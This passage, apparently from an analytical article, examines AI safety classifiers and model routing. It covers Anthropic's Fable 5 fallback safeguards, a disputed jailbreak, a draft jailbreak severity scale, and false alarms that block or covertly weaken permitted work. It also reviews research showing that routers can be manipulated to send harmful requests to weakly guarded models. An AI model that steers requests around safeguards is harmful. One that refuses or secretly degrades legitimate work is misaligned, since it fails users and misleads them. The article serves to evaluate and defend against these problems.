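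Anthropic called the bypass narrow and minor. It argued that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow one, nearly all releases would stop. It planned to make jailbreaks either limited in scope or very expensive to develop, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. For that reason it had begun keeping business customers' data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which is a drawback for customers who want their requests to stay private.

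Independent evidence supports part of this argument. The UK government, summarising two years of tests by AISI, says that every system tested could be bypassed in some way. Yet according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, US officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No company could have met that demand. But the fact that all systems have weaknesses doesn't settle whether a company should rely on one when releasing its most capable model to everyone.

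Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's findings, Fortune (2026) reports. She went further than Anthropic and maintained that no jailbreak had happened at all, according to Techzine, which also reports her saying that she was the only outside expert to have read the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers. She makes a strong case that such requests are valuable to defenders, but Anthropic had deliberately trained its classifiers to flag some of this work, so by the company's own settings the classifier had still missed something.

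More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. In a letter quoted by Fortune, they argued that Fable 5 offered no unique advantage because AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. That is true of AI models as a group, but Anthropic's own tests show a wide gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in writing exploits. The experts' argument is therefore much stronger for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report than for the underlying model's full capabilities.

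The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But the verdict comes from Anthropic's post, which includes none of CAISI's measurements. Even a classifier that is extremely strong compared with others can miss a particular kind of request.

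### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% is recall for one known technique, not for cyberattacks in general. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied their wording. Even slight variations can matter a great deal, as they did for the early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Anthropic's classifier may handle them much better, since it is a different system and the company also trains its classifiers on automatically generated attacks. Only a test on techniques the developers had not seen would show whether it does.

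Someone who keeps trying may also get past a 99% block rate eventually. They would gain little if, as Anthropic claims, the answers that get through contain little useful detail.

The new classifier wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but coding is so common that even a small increase affects a lot of people. For example, if the false alarm rate rose by half a percentage point, there would be 5,000 more false alarms for every million harmless coding requests.

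It isn't clear that this was a good tradeoff. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so sending similar requests to it does little to keep those flaws from an attacker. The new classifier improves safety mainly if it also stops the technique from working on harder code, where Fable 5 can find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic describes what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. Part of the benefit was surely that the government agreed to lift the controls, which matters to Anthropic and its customers but doesn't reduce risk.

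### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It soon published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
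- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak has exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

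Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at level 0. A technique that is public, effortless and effective on every target still counts as informational if weaker tools can do the same things. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

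If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would presumably also be level 0. But the scale wouldn't have ended the argument with the government, because officials could have replied that assessors should score what the technique might unlock on harder code instead of what the researchers found. The draft allows a higher rating only after a jailbreak has produced something severe, so an official who wants to act before that happens will find the scale too lenient.

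It also matters who judges whether a safeguard failed. SecurityWeek describes a separate case in which a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Routing makes such confusion easy because an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may come from the fallback model. Anthropic may well have been right, but here, as in Amazon's case, it was judging a failure of its own product. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, complains of this as an outside tester in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave finds that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

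Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The system is still a proposal, and because the Forum is made up of AI companies, it doesn't resolve Gleave's complaint unless outsiders also help decide the scores.

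### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has continued to rely on classifiers for later versions of Fable. It narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, but it chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because that model had stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer unintended flags than Fable 5 had at launch. A developer can widen the range of requests it means to block while making fewer mistakes outside that range. However, the wider margin makes false alarms hard to compare between versions, since a harmless request inside it now counts as an intended block.

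Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest level on the draft scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks rated high or medium. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the next version as the company's most capable model for technical work. No publicly reported bypass of either version has led to another withdrawal.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that the classifiers miss nothing, because people who successfully misuse a model have reason to hide it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe another check at Anthropic, in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. They report that since June this check has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed. Some of that misuse may fall outside the areas the routing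 classifiers cover, so the finding doesn't provide a miss rate for them. But it means that serious misuse went unnoticed for a time even though Anthropic was watching closely for it.

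## What do false alarms cost, and can they be reduced?

False alarms from Fable 5's classifiers give most people a slightly weaker answer now and then, but they can prevent biologists and security engineers from using the model for most of their work. Anthropic has sharply reduced the number of fallbacks since the launch, partly by retraining its classifiers and partly by allowing requests it used to block. The largest reduction was in biology, but Anthropic's announcement of it doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from weakening safety.

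### Why an average hides the burden

Anthropic's launch figure, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average across all users. Suppose that biologists and security engineers account for 3% of sessions, and that 80% of their sessions trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be only 3.4%, but these specialists would account for 71% of all fallbacks.

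Those shares are invented, but outside tests of Fable 5 found differences at least as large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, collects the results. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on ten tests, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

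Counting sessions also doesn't show how much work a flag interrupts, because a session counts once whether the user loses the answer to one question or an hour of a coding agent's work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

### What happened to benchmark scores

Benchmarks give the best public measurements of how much these interruptions lower performance. The table compares scores with and without some effect of the safeguards. The Fable 5 scores come from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and the Terminal-Bench scores come from *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September launch post for the next version.

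| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | Same change in scoring |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.8% | 17.6% | Opus 4.8 took over some tasks from Fable 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 60.9% | 55.8% | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards |

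Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, although none of its answers had changed. The 37.6 points it lost, about 40% of its second-place score, came from questions that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly after Fable 5's classifiers flagged them. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 85% of the flagged questions correctly, because Fable 5 left it only 44.4% of the test to answer. The effect of each false alarm depended more on whether a fallback was set up than on the classifier, since users with a fallback lost very little on these questions and developers without one got no answer.

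On Agents' Last Exam, the fallback model was a poorer substitute. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled by itself and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The switch to a weaker model is a likelier cause of this gap than a difference in task difficulty, because the diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 23.8% on Fable 5's own tasks and 24.0% when the diverted tasks were included.

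The Terminal-Bench comparison is cleaner because the underlying model is identical. The stricter safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points, even though Opus models completed the tasks Fable wasn't allowed to do.

Evaluators have no common rule for scoring tasks on which safeguards intervene. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for those tasks. On other tests in the same chart, it counted the answers that Opus models gave instead. To judge what Fable can do for a particular kind of work, a reader needs to know which rule the evaluator used and how often the safeguards intervened.

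### The "safety penalty" for defenders

Security teams complain about lost time more than lost accuracy. In *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that safeguards designed for the general public obstruct people who investigate attacks. An analyst may need a model to unscramble malware or explain a working exploit. If the model refuses, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during the attack. Bianco argues that attackers don't have this problem because they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards.

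Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and most organisations couldn't switch so quickly.

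This is a serious harm, but one incident doesn't show how often it happens. Bianco gives no refusal rates and advises security teams to measure their own. He also doesn't say whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal. If it was a classifier, rerouting might have helped, provided the fallback model would examine the evidence.

Whether the safeguards burden defenders more than attackers depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Bianco says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If that is also true for writing exploits, the safeguards mainly burden defenders. But Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differed by nearly 80 percentage points on the Firefox test. If open-weight models are closer to Opus 4.8 than to Mythos 5, attackers who have to use them also lose much of that capability.

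### How Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards

To avoid delaying Fable 5 by weeks or months, Anthropic had launched it with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic replaced that classifier with a narrower one, in five steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, or written rules, to describe harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
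3. It produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, so the update helped patients and students much more than biologists, whom the fallbacks had affected most.

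An 85% drop in flags doesn't by itself show that the classifier got better. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 990 harmless and 10 dangerous, and the new one flags 150 of them. If the 850 it no longer flags were all harmless, the new classifier is far better. But Anthropic could have produced the same drop by raising the old classifier's threshold, and several of the dangerous requests might then have gone unflagged.

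Anthropic says the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests, and rewriting the rules and retraining should achieve more than moving a threshold. But in its announcement, Anthropic says only that the new version "would still generally trigger" on the content it should block, and gives no recall for either version, on plain or disguised requests. The announcement's diagram also shows the new boundary closer to dual-use content, which leaves less room for error and makes recall at that boundary more important than before. Testing both versions on the same dangerous requests would show whether the number of misses had changed.

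It is also unclear which requests the 85% reduction covers. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description covers a narrower and easier set of questions, so working scientists could have seen a much smaller reduction.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reduced flags partly by changing what it blocks. It expected users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. One reason is that Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had restricted in Fable 5. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to Opus models. Allowing source-code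 searches helps the people who request them, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. It is unclear how much of the expected reduction came from better classification. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

A false alarm does more harm if the user doesn't know about it. At launch, Fable 5 gave no notice when it degraded answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

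Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised, said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A visible safeguard may need to flag more requests because its notices help people probe the classifier, so the provider has to block a wider range to get the same protection. A hidden safeguard reveals much less, so the provider can target it more narrowly and interrupt fewer harmless users.

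A harmless user who is wrongly flagged is worse off if the model's answer is secretly weakened than if a notice appears. A user who sees a notice can try another model or report the mistake, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may act on it, or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. The provider also loses the complaints that would help it find false alarms. Even a very low rate of false alarms can damage trust, because every user who gets a disappointing answer has reason to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened.

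Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his research in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. Notifying users of the restriction addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't address Howard's complaint about the power Anthropic holds over other researchers.

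Test results can be hard to reproduce even when rerouting is visible. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so repeating a test may send different questions to the fallback model. To make a result repeatable, a researcher would need to record both the model that answered and the classifier version.

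### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

OpenAI had received similar complaints in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the company limited high-risk cyber uses to vetted professionals and withheld the full developer interface, which would have let people automate use of the model at scale. For everyone else, classifiers monitored Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2.

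At first, users could lose the newer model without any notice. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A later line in the post suggests the problem came back even though the customer had verified their identity. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted OpenAI's plan to add notices about rerouting throughout Codex.

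*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide for developers, reports that Codex was showing a notice by April. It also says that after repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute everything from an account until the user verifies their identity or the restriction ends. A few false alarms about login code could therefore move a person's unrelated work to a weaker model. Since a classifier's errors about one person tend to repeat, this rule will most affect people whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

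The guide says that developers have reported dozens of false alarms. The flagged work included handling logins and reading network data, but also redesigning a user interface and speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. These reports show what kinds of mistakes happen but don't establish how many. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes the safeguards on its developer interface, says only that the company expects them to affect "a small portion of traffic" and that they may occasionally flag legitimate work. The number of Codex users OpenAI wrongly rerouted remains unknown.

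### Verified access for professionals

Some false alarms would remain even if a classifier understood every request perfectly. A provider might receive 1,000 identical requests for a penetration test, 990 from consultants with the system owner's permission and 10 from criminals. A classifier that reads only the text has to treat them all alike, so it produces either 990 false alarms or 10 misses. If the provider instead checks identities, approves 800 of the consultants and mistakenly one criminal, and blocks everyone else, there are 190 false alarms and one miss. Both numbers are lower because the identity check gives the provider information about the users that the requests didn't contain.

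Asking users to explain themselves in the prompt is no substitute, because a criminal can also claim to have permission. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Approved users get models such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with less restrictive classifiers. Individuals, including independent researchers and freelance bug hunters, can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. Anthropic considers an applicant's work, legal environment and customers, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Anthropic and the US government jointly review organisations for Specialized Access.

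Applicants give up several things in return:

- Privacy. Anthropic's identity checks can require an official ID and a selfie, which the contractor Persona collects and holds. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations have an exemption.
- Time. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and the reply may be a request for more information.
- Convenience. Members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a form of login that resists phishing and stop using API keys, the passwords that let software connect to a model.
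- Freedom to use the model for clients. Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. A company that wants to do security work for customers has to apply separately for each service, and Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

The login rules guard against account theft, because a thief who steals a verified account also gets its weaker safeguards. Data retention lets Anthropic look for misuse by people it approved by mistake, but it is an obstacle for security teams that handle confidential evidence. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic now plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves.

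Biologists have had to wait longer for access than security researchers. Anthropic developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, but as of September it had enrolled only its first participants. Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in both fields. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers and companies, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work.

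Verification helps people who do sensitive work every week much more than someone who only occasionally has a security problem to fix. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer didn't want to wait days, hand over an ID and accept data retention for a chance of approval, and used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 instead. Anthropic says all its users may find vulnerabilities in their own code and patch known ones, so under its rules this was probably a false alarm. A more accurate classifier would have helped this engineer more than a verification programme.

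## Does a router built to save money send sensitive requests to the wrong model?

A cost router can easily send sensitive requests to the wrong model, because it predicts only how much a stronger model would improve the answer. In tests of older routers, most harmful requests went to a weak model that complied with all of them, and private requests got no special protection. Cost routing is common. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a paper on testing routers, lists GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among commercial products that use routing, and treats safety-aware routing as separate from research on routing for quality and cost.

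### What a cost router learns

RouteLLM, a widely studied family of open-source cost routers, learned from comparisons between two models' answers. According to Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin's *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), its training data combined 80,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, with 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. From this data, the router learned to estimate the probability that a strong model's answer to a request would beat a weak model's. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the strong model answers. Raising the threshold saves money by sending more requests to the weak model.

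This estimate measures how much the strong model would improve the answer, though people often call it a difficulty score. The improvement is very small on easy requests, where both models succeed, and on the hardest ones, where both fail.

A router built to save money chooses a model by how difficult the request is, which has little to do with how dangerous or private it is. A proof in number theory is hard but contains nothing to protect, while making an email more polite is easy even if the email contains a patient's diagnosis. The router will probably send that email to the cheap model. The diagnosis stays private if the model happens to run on the hospital's own servers, but it leaves the hospital if the model belongs to an outside provider.

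For dangerous requests, the votes may even favor the wrong model. If a strong model refuses and a weak one complies, a voter who wanted an answer may prefer the weak model. The router would then learn that the strong model offers no advantage on such requests.

### Routing by topic

Cost routers don't seem to measure difficulty very well either. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 tasks. They measured how closely the chosen model's ability followed a task's difficulty, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. No setting scored above 0.20. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. No router did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same total cost. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also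 found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, couldn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

Routing requests by topic can be a reasonable way to save money. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to fourteen models and found 29 that the best model got wrong but another got right. Assigning each type of task to one model in advance corrected 21 of those errors, although Lee chose the assignments using the same questions.

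But a router that goes by topic may also treat sensitive topics differently without anyone intending it. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* measured this on real chatbot requests, using RouteLLM and an open router from the company Not Diamond. With each router set to send half of all non-sensitive requests to the strong model, the study compared how often sensitive requests and others of similar length reached that model. The table shows the difference for each topic, in percentage points.

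| Topic | RouteLLM | Not Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −33 | −15 |
| Harassment | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm | −19 | −3 |
| Violence | +7 | −5 |
| Sexual content | +10 | −5 |

The medical figures are less certain than the others because the labels behind them failed the study's own accuracy check. Not Diamond's gap for self-harm could be zero. RouteLLM's gap for self-harm is the most worrying for safety because the router sent only about a third of those requests to its stronger model, whereas OpenAI chose to send distressed users to a reasoning model.

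The strong model has a smaller advantage on sensitive topics, but this explains only a minor part of why the routers send it fewer of these questions. In the study's test with exam questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law, the routers sent these questions to the strong model 13 to 42 points less often than other questions. A router given advance information about which model would answer correctly would have done so only 1 to 11 points less often.

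Both routers in this study are old, and Not Diamond's was built to choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wang and colleagues tested current routers, but on tasks such as coding, maths and office work. It is therefore unclear whether today's commercial routers handle a message about self-harm any better.

### The 2025 test of harmful and private requests

In April 2025, Kassem and colleagues published one of the first tests of how cost-saving routers handle harmful requests. They tested three versions of RouteLLM, which chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and two routers from Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which chose between models from a single developer. The table shows where the routers sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests.

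| Router | Sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 48% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 69% |

Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones but complied with 60% of those the researchers had reworded to be persuasive. At these rates, a system using the first router in the table would have complied with 96% of the plainly worded requests. Choosing between the two models at random would have cut that to 50%, and sending every request to GPT-4o would have cut it to zero.

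It isn't clear why the routers behaved this way. Kassem and colleagues blame the training data, and report that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples. But they also write that the harmful examples were mostly labelled for the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly different pair of models. On 250 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral-8x7B to 76%. The researchers then set four routers to send half the prompts to each model. Splitting the prompts at random would be expected to give a rate of about 43%, the average of the two, and the routers' measured rates were between 40% and 45%. The routers' choice of prompts therefore made little difference, but sending half of them to Mixtral produced roughly four times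 as many harmful answers as sending them all to GPT-4o.

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and a small model released today may refuse far more. The 96% is therefore no guide to current systems. The calculation behind it still applies, though. If a share s of harmful requests goes to the strong model, and the two models comply at rates h₁ (strong) and h₂ (weak), the system complies at a rate of:

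s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

Adding a cheap model with poor safeguards raises this rate unless the router keeps harmful requests away from that model, and a router built to save money isn't trained to do that.

A weaker model can be a suitable place to send a dangerous request. Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's fallback model partly because it was less capable, but Opus 4.8 also has safeguards. Mistral-7B was less capable but had almost no resistance to harmful requests. A compliance rate doesn't measure how useful its answers would be to a criminal. They may have been of little use, but a provider still wouldn't want its service to give them.

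Kassem and colleagues also sent 200 requests containing personal data through a router that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. They describe the split between the models as balanced and found no cause for concern. However, *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* points out that their own chart shows 146 of the 200 going to GPT-4o, including 33 of the 50 about healthcare. An organisation that ran Mistral-7B on its own machines and bought access to GPT-4o would have sent 73% of these requests to an outside provider. An even split would still have sent half of them there, so a balanced split does not show that a router protects personal data.

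### RerouteGuard and manipulated requests

Earlier work had shown that people can manipulate a router's decision by adding text to a request. Zhang and colleagues sort the resulting harm into three kinds:

- Higher cost: easy requests go to the expensive model, and the operator pays for ability that nobody needed.
- Lower quality: hard requests go to the weak model, and the user gets a worse answer.
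- Unsafe answers: harmful requests go to whichever model has the poorest safeguards.

A malicious user would cause the unsafe answers. For the other two, the researchers imagine someone who intercepts and alters other people's requests.

Their proposed defence, RerouteGuard, is a small language model that checks each request before the router reads it. The researchers trained it to tell whether two requests belong to the same group (normal or manipulated). In use, it pairs each new request with four normal ones and blocks the new request if most of the pairs don't match. This takes about nine milliseconds. The comparisons seem to be essential, because a version that judged each request alone wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal requests in two of the four test sets.

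The paper reports that RerouteGuard detected 100% of manipulated requests. It gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in the introduction but below 4% in the conclusion. On a separate set of difficult but unmanipulated requests, the detector wrongly flagged about 4%. These false alarms are particularly bad because they block the requests that most need the strong model.

When manipulated requests are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were manipulated, a detector that caught every manipulated request but also flagged 2.5% of normal ones would be right in only about 4% of its flags. An operator could limit the harm from false alarms by sending flagged requests to a fixed default model instead of blocking them.

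The perfect detection rate also applies only to known methods. When testers had full access to the detector and designed their attempts around it, 26% to 32% succeeded. The researchers built the training data around attempts to raise costs, so the results are weaker evidence about unsafe answers. RerouteGuard also detects signs of manipulation, not harm, so it isn't designed to catch a harmful request in plain words that the cost router happens to send to the weak model.

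### What carries over to safety routing

Safety routers and cost routers share a basic weakness. Both use a fairly small model to score text that an untrusted person wrote, and the score determines what happens next, so a disguised request that the model misclassifies can affect either kind of router. But the error rates of cost routers are a poor estimate of those of safety routers.

A cost router such as RouteLLM learns from labels that record which answer people or a judging model preferred, whereas a safety classifier learns from examples that somebody has marked as harmful or private. The classifier therefore at least has a chance to learn which requests are sensitive.

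Someone with bad intentions wants a cost router to choose the model with the weakest safeguards, but wants a safety router such as Fable 5's to choose the most capable model. A gateway that uses a single score for both jobs would probably help that person in one of these ways.

Some errors also do more harm than others. An operator can judge a cost-saving router by its average quality, because a few poor answers may be acceptable in exchange for a large saving. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which that average hides a serious safety failure. A cheap model is right on 99% of all traffic, but the remaining 1% consists entirely of patients' questions about how certain medicines interact, and it gets all of them wrong. The router still meets a target of 99% of the best model's quality. The paper proposes a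 minimum quality for each group of requests, but the operator then has to know which groups need protecting.

Even with better labels, a router can struggle with new categories of harm. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tests routers that try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. The routers ranked a request that would produce a harmful answer above one that wouldn't 86% of the time when the test requests came from familiar categories of harm, but only 65% of the time when the categories were new. Guessing would score 50%. With new categories, the router almost always chose the same model for every request, and its median improvement over a single model chosen using the training data was zero.

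Skipping the router and using the safest model for everything could lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Of 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. These results concern harmful requests, and a detector for card numbers has a much more stable target.

### Who supplies the trusted metadata?

Elbakoury and colleagues argue that classifying a request's risk is a policy decision about which failures are acceptable, not an estimate of difficulty. They recommend giving the learned router less authority and basing routing on information the application controls, such as the declared task type, the user's account level and a fixed list of safety rules. These rules should override the learned router, so that nothing a user writes can relax them.

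This works well inside a single organisation. A hospital can mark every request from its patient-records system as private, and the gateway can send them all to a local model without reading them. The rule would protect even a request with no name or number for a detector to find. Meta's experience with its own data also supports the idea, since knowing where a field came from corrected mistakes that better instructions had not.

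An application's label can be wrong, however. Suppose a company has 20 applications that each send the same number of private requests. A text classifier with 95% recall misses 5% of them, spread across all the applications. If the company relies on labels instead and mislabels one application as harmless, it also misses 5%, but all of them come from that application. The labelling mistake is much easier to find, because somebody can check 20 labels far more quickly than thousands of requests.

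The company can also use both methods and let either one restrict a request, without letting the other lift the restriction. In this example, the classifier would catch 95% of the private requests from the mislabelled application, and total misses would fall to 0.25%. The drawback is that every harmless question from the other 19 applications would also stay on the local model.

Labels are least useful for a general chat assistant, where people use the same window for holiday plans and customer complaints. The application can label the request only as a chat, so the system has to read the text to tell whether it is medical or financial. Elbakoury and colleagues' sample classifier reads the user's request once and returns both a difficulty rating and a risk rating. A fixed rule that depends on that risk rating will fail whenever the rating is wrong.

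The rule also has to send each request to the right model. In the design they describe, medical, legal, financial and security questions often go to the strongest model. That makes sense for a question about medicines, but it could be the worst choice for a request to attack a computer network, or for a bank record if the strongest model belongs to an outside company. They do warn that operators should base such rules on how well each model has performed on that kind of task, not on its size or price.

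Most of the metadata a public provider receives comes from people it doesn't know. An outside developer who wants the strongest model has an incentive to declare a harmless purpose, and anyone using a stolen account gets its owner's access level. Identity checks like those in Anthropic's verification programme make some of this information more trustworthy. But they don't verify what each request is for, so an approved security tester can still ask for something the approval was not meant to cover.

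## Which requests does the classifier never see?

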